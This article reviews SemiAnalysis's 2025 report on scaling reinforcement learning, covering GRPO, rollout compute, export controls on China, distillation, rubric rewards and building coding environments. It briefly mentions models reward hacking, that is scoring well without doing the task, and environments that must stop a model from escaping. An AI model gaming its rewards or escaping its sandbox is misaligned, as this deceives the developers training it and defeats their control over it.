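# SemiAnalysis's 2025 report "Scaling Reinforcement Learning": its claims, its reception and how they have held up

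## What did the report say, and how was it received?

On 8 June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a long report, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. The firm covers chips and AI, sells its research by subscription, and has clients who invest in both. Dylan Patel, its founder, wrote the report with AJ Kourabi. They argued that reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and learns from its scores, had become the main source of progress in language models, and that AI companies were about to spend far more on it. Most of the report is about the practical obstacles to spending that money well.

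The report is industry analysis with no experiments of its own, and its evidence is of mixed quality. Much of it summarizes public documents, such as Alibaba's account of training its Qwen models and the safety report Anthropic released with Claude 4. Some of it relies on sources that outsiders can't check. For example, the authors say they "know at least 1 lab" that runs training work on idle servers, but don't name it. Other figures are the firm's own estimates, for instance that Chinese factories would make 380,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2025. SemiAnalysis's clients also have a financial stake in how much computing power AI companies will buy, which is the subject of the thesis. That is a reason to check the thesis against other people's evidence, though it doesn't make the thesis wrong.

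Most of the report is free, but the last part is behind a paywall. That part covers rival training methods, small models and OpenAI's plans for two future models, o4 and o5. The public knows it only through press accounts, so any description of it below is second-hand.

### How the training works

A language model first goes through pre-training, where it learns to predict text one fragment at a time from an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge, including about code, but nothing in pre-training checks whether the code it writes would run.

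Engineers can use RL to train a model to fix a bug, such as a date-reading function that crashes on 29 February. They give the model an environment, which is a working copy of the program with tools to open files, edit them and run commands. The task consists of an instruction ("fix the date function") and a grader, which here is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. The model reads some files, changes a few lines, perhaps runs the program, and stops. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader then runs the tests and returns a reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. This is a verifiable reward because the tests give a definite answer. An essay has no such test, so engineers can have a second model score it against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

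A learning rule turns the rewards into changes in the model. Patel and Kourabi explain the process through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the group. If $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

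where the mean and standard deviation run over all attempts at that task. Suppose the model tries the date bug eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25, so the two successes stand 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below it. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and the steps in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every one of them sits exactly at the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. So a useful task has to be one that the model sometimes gets right, and as the model improves, tasks that used to teach it something stop doing so.

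An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses a second model's predictions of future rewards as its point of comparison. GRPO saves memory by dropping this second model, called the critic. Patel and Kourabi still expected the largest labs to keep using private variants of PPO, because they are less limited by computing power than the open-source developers who adopted GRPO.

### The main claims

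The report opens with a chart of models getting better and cheaper at SWE-Bench, a test built from real software problems. It attributes both trends to RL, which taught models to reason at length before answering. A model that can stay on course for longer can also act as an agent, meaning it can plan, search the web, run calculations and carry a job through many steps. OpenAI's o1 is better evidence for this than the chart. OpenAI made o1 by doing RL on its existing model GPT-4o, and the largest gains came in subjects with verifiable rewards, as one would expect if RL was responsible. Falling prices are weaker evidence, because companies also cut prices for reasons unrelated to training.

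The report also claimed that labs were still spending little on RL compared with pre-training. Patel and Kourabi estimated that the hardware devoted to RL in 2025 amounted to tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. Their main argument was that labs would spend more on RL because a small outlay had already produced a large improvement. The o1 comparison cannot show whether returns hold up as spending rises.

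The report's boldest claim is that RL "could be the last paradigm needed before AGI" (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work). The free part of the report doesn't define AGI or argue for the claim. The closest it comes is a forecast that RL in verifiable subjects would lead to agents capable of "fully automated remote office work". A charitable reading is that reaching AGI requires no further invention on the scale of pre-training or RL, only engineering and money.

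An objection to this appeared within weeks in Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*. Taylor, who had led work on reasoning at Meta, pointed to Google's AlphaEvolve as a sign that the future isn't only RL. AlphaEvolve has a language model propose a change to a program, scores the result, stores it in a database, and draws on the best stored programs for the next round of proposals. The improvements accumulate in the database, whereas RL would put them in the model. This is an alternative use of computing power, though perhaps not a rival paradigm. Taylor thought the two could be complementary, and the interviewer, Nathan Lambert, guessed that the model inside AlphaEvolve had itself been trained with RL.

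Most of the report is about the obstacles to scaling reinforcement learning. Environments are hard to build and keep running. Good tasks are scarce, and writing them takes experts or a lot of computation. The hardware has to generate huge numbers of rollouts, which is more like serving a model to customers than like traditional training. Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

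Patel and Kourabi also wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reorganised teams because how fast a model runs now limits how fast it trains. They expected more frequent releases, since a company can keep doing RL on a model that customers are already using, as DeepSeek had just done with an updated R1. They thought China would fall behind in the medium term. American export rules had cut its companies off from Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running models, and fewer chips mean fewer rollouts.

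### "Already happening to some extent"

Near the end of the free part, Patel and Kourabi discuss recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will speed up the building of their successors, which will in turn speed up the next generation. They describe two routes. A better reasoning model is better at judging other models' answers, which improves the rewards in the next round of RL. Models can also do part of the engineering. Much of a lab's work consists of making better use of its hardware by writing faster low-level code, managing memory or tuning the settings of a training run. These coding tasks have measurable results, so a lab can do RL on them directly, and they write that labs had plenty of internal models made that way. Anthropic had tested Claude 4 on compilers, on low-level chip code and on using RL to train a four-legged robot. OpenAI's staff were using its coding tool,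 Codex, to help build the next version.

From these examples, "Scaling Reinforcement Learning" concludes that self-improvement "is already happening to some extent". The examples show models doing useful work inside the labs, but they do not show that this work makes each generation arrive sooner. The report acknowledges this limit: "Current models do not drastically speed up development." It adds that access to computing power also limits progress, and that freeing engineers from coding would not remove that limit. It expected tedious work to be automated first and research on new model designs later.

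The concession was a judgement on the models of June 2025 and can't be assumed to hold at the end of 2026. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that by January 2026 OpenAI had set itself the target of having autonomous AI researchers by March 2028. Anthropic projected that in 2027 systems like Claude would find breakthroughs on their own that would otherwise take years. These goals and forecasts are little evidence of how much research AI was doing at the time, but they show that within seven months the labs' stated plans had moved from help with code to research without a human in charge.

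### What the press picked up: o4 and GPT-4.1

Few people responded to the report directly. The earliest coverage found is a Chinese-language press article that was circulating within three days of the report's publication and led with the paywalled material. According to the article, SemiAnalysis had learned that OpenAI would build its next reasoning model, o4, by doing RL on GPT-4.1, and was also training a new model between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 in size.

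The reasoning, also second-hand, is as follows. A stronger base model gives a better result after RL, but RL needs so many rollouts that a very large base becomes prohibitively expensive to train. OpenAI had built o1 and o3 from GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 looked like the natural replacement because it was cheap to run and good at code, where Anthropic was ahead. The model in training could be medium-sized but not much bigger, because OpenAI's computing clusters would not grow much in 2025, before its Stargate data centres were ready.

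The article also described two ways to train one model in several subjects. A lab can train separate copies, one per subject, and then merge their weights (the numbers that make up a model). The Canadian company Cohere did this with its Command A model, and the merged model lost some of its coding ability. A lab can instead mix tasks from every subject into each training batch, which avoids this loss but requires teams to coordinate more closely. For small models, SemiAnalysis preferred distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one, because it needs fewer GPUs than RL.

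SemiAnalysis made a forecast about o4, but OpenAI never released a full version of that model. It had released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, almost two months before the report, and its next flagship, released in August, was GPT-5. The encyclopedia entry *OpenAI o4-mini* lists GPT-5 mini as that model's successor. A change of name would not count for much against the forecast, since OpenAI had already said that it wanted to merge its "o" models with its GPT models. If o4 became GPT-5, the forecast might still be right about the underlying model.

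In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote in SemiAnalysis that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the whole GPT-5 series. They took this as vindication, reasoning that if the base stayed the same for 18 months while the models kept improving, the gains must have come from post-training, and above all from RL. This is hard to reconcile with the account of the paywalled section, which presented the move from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 as a change of strategy. Both can be true only if GPT-4.1 has the same base model as GPT-4o.

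Outsiders disagreed about that. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated GPT-4.1 as a base model in its own right in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out. It based this on each model's price and knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives GPT-4.1 a "refreshed" cutoff of June 2024, and the group did not think that post-training could move such a date. The version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 and the one it released in April 2025 also had noticeably different scores, and the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, confirmed that they were different models. The group guessed that the first came from GPT-4o and the second from GPT-4.1. If so, the switch SemiAnalysis forecast for o4 had already happened with o3.

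The opposing evidence is more direct. Michelle Pokrass, who worked on GPT-4.1 at OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that the full-sized model was a "mid-train", meaning a freshness update to an existing pre-trained model, and that only the two smaller versions were newly pre-trained. She did not name the older model, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

An odd experimental result points to the same conclusion. Researchers had found that when a model that prefers a certain animal writes out lists of numbers, a second model trained on those numbers can pick up the same preference. This generally happens only when the two models share a starting point, and it happened between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

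GPT-4.1 is therefore most likely GPT-4o with further training on newer text. If so, the disagreement is partly about what counts as a new base model. AI Futures Project had said it would count such an update as "effectively" a new base model, while SemiAnalysis, by January 2026, was evidently counting from the original pre-training run. By SemiAnalysis's definition, a weaker form of the forecast still holds. GPT-5 may have started from the GPT-4.1 version, though there is no public confirmation either way, but this would have been an update to the old base and not much of a change in strategy. The update was still useful, as OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 21.4 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

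The medium-sized model is harder to trace. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had only by then fixed its pre-training problems. If a model between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 was in training in June 2025, their account implies that it had not become the base of any flagship by January. AI Futures Project was wrong here too, having expected GPT-5 to be built on GPT-4.5 or a model of similar size.

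### What specialists made of it

English-speaking specialists paid attention to other parts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the report's account of RL two sentences that same week in *AI #120*, his weekly roundup. He said it mostly seemed to be written for someone largely new to RL. That is a fair description of the free part, since a specialist would already have known most of the mechanisms from published papers. The one idea he singled out as interesting was spending computing power on making the environment detailed and realistic, as well as on the model practising inside it. He also noted that the chart of cost against performance was already out of date, because OpenAI had just cut the price of o3 by 80%. The cut involved no new training, and the model's results on the ARC-AGI test did not change afterwards.

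The roundup gave more space to the report's passage on China, quoting it at length in a separate discussion of export controls. It used the passage to support the view that Chinese companies were short of good chips and that smuggling might become their main source. Here it cited the report as evidence about chip supply, SemiAnalysis's specialty, and the report's argument about RL was incidental.

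Lambert's notes to the Taylor interview, from the summer of 2025, probably contain another response to the report. Lambert wrote that rubrics were the research area he was hearing most about, and credited SemiAnalysis with reporting that OpenAI was scaling up their use. He didn't say which SemiAnalysis report he meant, but the June one fits, since it describes OpenAI using rubrics to train models in safe behaviour and to train Deep Research, its tool for writing researched answers. Taylor agreed that rubrics were important and passed on a rumour that OpenAI had needed only 1,000 to 2,000 well-made ones for Deep Research.

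That credit is one line in an interview of more than an hour. Much of the interview is about questions Patel and Kourabi had raised: whether RL carries over beyond mathematics and code, what makes a good environment, and how to reward work that has no single right answer. These questions were common in the field by then, and still were after the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026, when The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a leader of OpenAI's post-training work, discussed RL's move from coding competitions into "messy, real-world work". Agreement or disagreement with SemiAnalysis in this later debate is evidence about its claims, but is not a response to the report.

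## Why did the report expect RL to absorb more computing power, and has it?

In RL, a model learns only from its own attempts, and each attempt requires running the model from start to finish. Running the model is called inference, while training in the narrow sense means changing its weights. Patel and Kourabi argued that RL is mostly inference, and they based predictions about chips, data centres and China on this. Whether labs will keep paying for that inference also depends on how much it improves their models.

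### Many attempts for one lesson

Take again the date bug, which the model fixed in two of its eight attempts. The mean reward was 0.25 and the standard deviation was 0.433, which gives these advantages:

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Every token (a fragment of text) that the model wrote during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. The division seems to be more a refinement than a necessity, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got similar results without it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

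In this example, the model made eight complete attempts at one task to learn a single lesson. Labs commonly use 8 or 16 attempts per task, and sometimes hundreds. In pre-training the text already exists, so the model can process a whole passage at once. In RL the model has to write each attempt one token at a time, often stopping to wait for a tool. If all the attempts at a task score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

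A year after the original report, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis trained open models on coding tasks for *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. One group of GPUs (the generator) produced rollouts, the model's attempts at the tasks, and another (the trainer) updated the weights. In all four case studies the generator was too slow, and the trainer was idle for 30% to 74% of the time. In one run the generator had 192 GPUs and the trainer had 64, yet the trainer was still idle 30% of the time. Some attempts took so long that the system started more than it needed and threw away the unfinished ones, about 60% of the total. In the run with the longest waits, the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of them on every attempt, so it learned nothing from those.

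These were fairly small runs with open-source software, and a company with more practice can do better. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics maker Xiaomi, gives the costs of a much larger run. Each update used about 25,000 rollouts (16 for each of 1,568 tasks), typically 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, rollouts accounted for 43.8% of the cost, updating the weights 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. Most of the grading cost was also inference, because the grader was partly a model that inspected and compared solutions. Patel and Kourabi were right that RL uses a lot of inference, but in a well-run system the updates can cost about as much as the rollouts.

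### Memory, distance and idle chips

While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid computing them again. A long rollout therefore uses a lot of memory, which limits how many rollouts can run at once. Patel and Kourabi expected this to make memory more important in chip design, even though RL used less raw calculation than pre-training. They singled out Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with a large shared memory, which can hold more and longer rollouts as well as bigger grading models.

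Later training runs support these claims. In one run by Chen and colleagues, the average number of tool calls per rollout rose from 20 to 51 during training, and rollouts grew longer as a result. Xiaomi's engineers sometimes had to restart their run because rollouts had filled the memory reserved for these stored results.

Patel and Kourabi also expected RL to make it easier to spread training across distant data centres. Pre-training needs tens of thousands of GPUs that have to be close together because they constantly exchange results. In RL, the model can generate each rollout independently, so one data centre can produce rollouts for a trainer in another. The start-up Prime Intellect had already trained a reasoning model, Intellect-2, on machines around the world.

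The difficulty is that a distant generator works with an old copy of the model. By the time a rollout arrives, the trainer may have changed the weights several times, and the rollout shows what the old model would do. Engineers correct for this with a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(\text{token})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the probability that the generator's copy gave a token, and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the probability that the trainer's copy gives it now. The ratio adjusts how strongly the token counts, and the trainer limits or ignores extreme values. Xiaomi at first ignored tokens with a ratio below 0.2 or above 5. Khatri and colleagues found that a system whose generators never stop for updates needed less computing power to reach about the same final performance as one that works in separate rounds. Their results were best when the trainer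 could run up to eight updates ahead of the generators.

This tolerance for delay is good evidence that RL can be spread out, but it doesn't show how far labs have spread it. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta cluster of 27 data centres on six campuses, one of which is at least 75 kilometres from the others. They write that pre-training can stay in one region while RL "can be spread globally quite easily". But they also work for SemiAnalysis, and they describe what the network permits without naming an RL run that used it.

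The prediction about idle chips has the least evidence behind it. A company that serves customers must own enough hardware for its busiest hour. At other times, some of that hardware is idle and can generate rollouts or other training data at almost no extra cost. The economics make sense, but Patel and Kourabi's only example was the lab they didn't name.

### China's chips

Patel and Kourabi forecast that China would fall behind, largely because of the American ban on Nvidia's H20 chip, which they rated above the H100 for inference. They estimated that China had missed out on millions of chips. They wrote that DeepSeek was already rationing its computing power, serving customers at a slow 20 tokens per second to keep more hardware for its own use.

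Washington relented on the ban in July 2025, a month after the report came out, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In January 2026 the US began to consider export licences for the H200, a more powerful chip. The first few reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August, when Chinese-made chips already dominated the market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company could buy up to about 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. In November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that the company left such sales out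 of its next forecast.

So the shortage of American chips outlasted the ban, partly because of China's own policy. Its effect on Chinese models is harder to judge. In a July 2026 article, Kan and colleagues called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". They also wrote that two Chinese models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, had beaten Meta's new model on most tests, although Meta has far more hardware. Xiaomi's larger model scored 71.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, against 74.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit security flaws, where Xiaomi's model scored 47.9 against 70.0. The shortage may well have slowed Chinese RL, but Chinese companies still got close to the leaders on some of the tasks RL teaches best.

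### Getting more from the same chips

According to press reports, the paid section based its case for distilling small models on Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and trained it separately with RL and with distillation. RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation 1,800, about a tenth as much. Distillation also gave better results. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 55.0% to 67.6% with RL and to 74.4% with distillation.

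Alibaba also measured how often at least one of 64 attempts was right. RL left that figure at 90.0%, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. This suggests that RL made the small model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation helped it solve new ones.

Alibaba used "on-policy" distillation, in which the small model writes its own attempts and the teacher guides it token by token. The saving therefore can't come from avoiding rollouts, as the press account suggests. A more likely reason is that the student gets feedback on every token, whereas RL gives it one score for a whole attempt. The 1,800 hours exclude the computing power used to make the teacher, which had itself been through RL. Distillation can therefore pass on what a large model has learned with little computing power, but a lab still has to run RL on the large model first.

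Xiaomi has tried, on a large scale, the paid section's other reported technique, mixing subjects in each training batch. Its mixture was 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general use of tools, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following long contexts, and scores rose in coding, office automation and design during the same run. Scheduling was the hard part because the average duration of a rollout varied by a factor of 66 across 25 sources of tasks. If Xiaomi had taken rollouts as they finished, quick tasks would have taken up too much of each batch, so it wrote software to keep the proportions steady. After the mixed run, Xiaomi still trained the model further by distillation from several specialist teachers, some of them for subjects in which rewards are hard to define.

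### How much labs now spend

In June 2025 Patel and Kourabi asked what it would take for spending on RL to "match and exceed" spending on pre-training. DeepSeek is one of the few companies that publish the figures needed to answer this. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training. Khatri and colleagues put the RL for R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model built on V3, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of V3's pre-training. They also note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

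xAI went furthest. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 it showed a chart on which RL had roughly caught up with pre-training. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, reproduces this chart, and thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from the same point. Kourabi and Patel gave lower estimates for Google and for Alibaba's Qwen.

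| Model | RL or all post-training, as a share of pre-training compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | GPU-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | Khatri and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | under 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen, January 2026 | about 5% | estimate by Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's chart, as read by Ord |

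RL clearly uses more computing power than it did in 2024, but on these figures, few models at the start of 2026 used as much for RL as for pre-training. Gemini 2.5 Pro also fits poorly with the report's larger thesis, since Google built a leading model with very little post-training.

### What the spending buys

Khatri and colleagues ran the most careful public test of whether more RL keeps helping. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours training models, mostly one with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Performance followed an S-shaped curve:

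$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \cdot \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the computing power spent on RL so far. $R_C$ is the model's average reward at that point, measured as the share of attempts it gets right on problems kept out of training. $R_0$ is its starting reward, and $A$ is the ceiling its reward would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the climb is. If $B$ is 1, the model has made 91% of the possible gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a further tenfold increase only takes it to 99%.

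For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the next 50,000. The model's results followed the forecast closely. A company can use such forecasts to abandon a poor method before spending millions on it. The ceiling, $A$, depends on the method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Some other methods that looked good early on had lower ceilings.

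The study supports Patel and Kourabi's view that labs can scale RL up in an orderly way. It also shows that the gains run out with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a lab that wants further gains needs better methods, larger models or new tasks. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage began to level off beyond 32 billion. Training on mathematics barely helped with code or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. If transfer between subjects is just as limited in bigger models, labs will need to run RL in each subject they care about. Patel and Kourabi expected them to do this across hundreds of subjects.

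Ord's argument is a more direct challenge. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one showing the effect of more RL and the other the effect of letting the finished model think for longer. Both plotted compute on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold increase. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. Ord concluded that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to go from 20% to 80%, though the scores he reports imply a figure between 4,000 and 8,000. A later chart, in which o1 and o3 together went from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, is roughly consistent with his estimate.

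Scaling RL was still cheap at first, Ord argued, because it started from almost nothing. If RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, using ten times more of it raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". Further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking, which adds to the cost every time the model is used.

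Critics replied that comparisons between released models are confounded. Ord also compares o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, but OpenAI may have changed the base model and much else between them, as the dispute over GPT-4.1 shows. This objection is weaker against the original o1 chart, which follows one model through its training. Critics also argued that the long thinking need not be permanent, because a lab can let a model think at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to reach them more quickly. They added that RL may let a model solve problems that the older one could not solve however long it thought. Ord accepts that RL makes longer thinking useful, and regards this as its main benefit.

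The slope may also be shallow because models tend to write longer and longer rollouts during RL. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more updates, which could by itself halve the slope. A lab might gain more from the same compute by controlling length, and Xiaomi penalised successful rollouts that were longer than necessary.

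Ord's claim that each further gain takes much more computing power than the last is well supported, and RL enthusiasts say something similar. Chen and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that performance rises with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. The forecast that RL will soon become unaffordable has much weaker support, because it extrapolates from a few trend lines in one company's mathematics scores from 2024 and 2025, and Khatri and colleagues showed how much such lines depend on the training method.

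In a January 2026 article, SemiAnalysis took OpenAI's progress on an old base model as vindication. That progress is evidence that post-training can produce large gains, but it is little evidence of how those gains will grow with spending. In the same article, Kourabi and Patel credit scaled-up pre-training with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google.

Xiaomi's paper shows more clearly what an RL run achieved for the money. The company spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, whose DeepSWE score rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and $0.9 million on the smaller one, which rose from 48.7 to 65.7. These are good returns on sums that are small for a large company, and both models were still improving late in training, though unevenly. But the previous version of the larger model scored only 19.0 on the same test, so nearly three quarters of the improvement between versions came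 before this RL run. Xiaomi had already trained the new model on a large collection of text that included records of AI agents at work. Some of those agents may have learned their skills through RL, in which case part of the earlier gain also came from RL.

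## How are RL environments built, and did they become the bottleneck?

A lab that spends more on RL needs a steady supply of new tasks. Patel and Kourabi expected that supply to run short. They thought reliable environments would be "in extreme demand" and that start-ups would form to sell them.

### What an environment has to do

Setting up one environment for the date bug is easy, but running thousands at once is hard. Each one has to respond quickly, because the model waits for each result before its next step. It has to stay up for the whole rollout and recover from a crash without losing the work. It also has to be secure against outside intruders and prevent the model from escaping. Models can also overload the machine by accident. Most environments run on CPUs, so a lab has to maintain a second fleet of machines alongside its GPUs.

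The environment also has to resemble the real work closely enough for skills to carry over, and it has to be very hard to exploit. Even a model that learns to pass the tests without cheating may not learn to write good code.

Patel and Kourabi's example of a difficult environment was computer use, in which a model operates a browser or desktop. Real websites unpredictably put up captchas and other defences against bots, which makes failures hard to debug. Each rollout needs a virtual machine and a browser connection that stay stable for hours, and the screenshots take up memory. The reward comes only at the end, and the whole attempt shares one advantage, so an early wrong click gets as much credit as the later clicks that made up for it. Longer jobs make this worse because a single score has to cover more decisions.

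Kourabi and Patel proposed spending more on "environment compute", the computing power that runs the environment rather than the model. A realistic environment that is hard to cheat might use tens or hundreds of processors at once. Later environments might simulate physical equipment, which requires GPUs that can render graphics, and most AI chips can't. An environment could even be a real laboratory, in which the model adjusts a furnace and reads the temperature. The idea is plausible, but the report has no measurements of how much a model gains from extra realism. In their January 2026 sequel, they cited a start-up, Periodic Labs, that was building such a laboratory. They said these projects would grow slowly because one biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money.

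### Rewards for work without an answer key

Patel and Kourabi wrote that labs were already using rubrics to do RL in areas such as writing and strategy, where some people doubted it could work at all.

Their first example was OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a method for teaching models when to refuse a request. OpenAI gave a model its written safety policies along with each request and had it reason about which rules applied. It then removed the policies from these examples and trained the model on them, so that it learned to recall the rules unaided. In the RL stage that followed, a judging model with access to the policies scored the answers. Nobody had to write sample answers by hand, and the improvement carried over to unfamiliar safety situations. This was a fairly easy case, though, because OpenAI already had detailed written rules. Some of the improvement may have come from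 training on the examples rather than from RL.

The other main example was HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 conversations about health, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote the rubrics, in which each criterion carries points, and harmful advice carries negative points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

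$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising them to call an ambulance, 5 for explaining why, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −10 for suggesting they wait until morning. An answer with the ambulance advice and the question about when the pain began scores 15 out of 20, or 0.75. If it also includes the suggestion to wait, it scores 5 out of 20, or 0.25.

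HealthBench is a test, but Patel and Kourabi argued that labs can use RL to improve anything they can measure this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), published the following month, was one early attempt. The survey's account of HealthBench suggests that raising the average reward, as RL does, may do little for rare and dangerous failures. Average scores had doubled within a year, but performance fell by a third in the worst cases, and models remained unreliable in emergencies.

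### Fewer than 4,000 questions

Alibaba's Qwen3 seems to show that RL needs very little data. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes an RL stage that used only 3,995 questions, each with a way to check the answer. Over 170 training steps, the largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

Those questions had to be new to the model, spread over many topics, and as hard as possible while still solvable by the model. The only sure way to find out whether a model can solve a question is to have it try. The previous stage, which used worked examples to teach the model to reason, had needed filtering too. One model removed questions whose answers were hard to check and questions it could answer without reasoning. Another attempted each remaining question several times, and people checked the answers to the ones it kept failing.

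Patel and Kourabi concluded that RL is efficient with data and wasteful with compute. That seems right, though neither they nor Alibaba says how much compute the filtering took. They also pointed to a later stage of RL on more than 20 kinds of task, but Alibaba doesn't give the number of examples for it. They wrote that the number was much larger than 4,000 and that Alibaba had an interest in looking efficient. This is a reasonable guess.

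From this, SemiAnalysis argued that good data would become a "moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. A company with records of how people use its product could train its own model, perhaps through OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine Tuning service, which they called underrated. The idea has held up better than the service. By January they thought the service was unstable and too expensive for most customers, and that start-ups did the same job for a fifth of the price. But Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, had used their customers' data to train competitive models.

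### How a code change becomes a task

Labs don't publish their methods for building coding environments, so Kourabi and Patel used a public project as a stand-in. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) started with about 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from the code-sharing site GitHub, each linked to a written description of a problem. The researchers kept the roughly 153,400 that solved the problem, were accepted, changed no more than 15 files and included tests.

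They split each change into the fix, which they hid, and the tests, which became the grader. A language model then read the project's documentation and wrote instructions for installing it, with up to three versions and corrections when something failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, they ran the tests with and without the fix. A task was valid if:

- at least one test failed without the fix;
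- every test that had failed passed with the fix;
- every test that had passed still passed.

For the date bug, the test for 29 February would have to fail at first and then pass, while the tests for other dates would have to pass both times. 21,336 tasks remained, just under 5% of the original pull requests.

A valid task can still have a description that is too vague or tests that reject a correct solution. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgements to spot these faults. It was 67% accurate at judging whether tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It was 79% accurate at judging whether descriptions were clear, which was no better than always giving the more common answer.

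Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each program by deliberately adding bugs to a working version. It keeps bugs that make at least one test fail. Kourabi and Patel thought the leading labs probably combined the two methods. They also believed demand for code was so high that buyers were acquiring failed start-ups to get their private programs.

### Prices, and the shortage of good tasks

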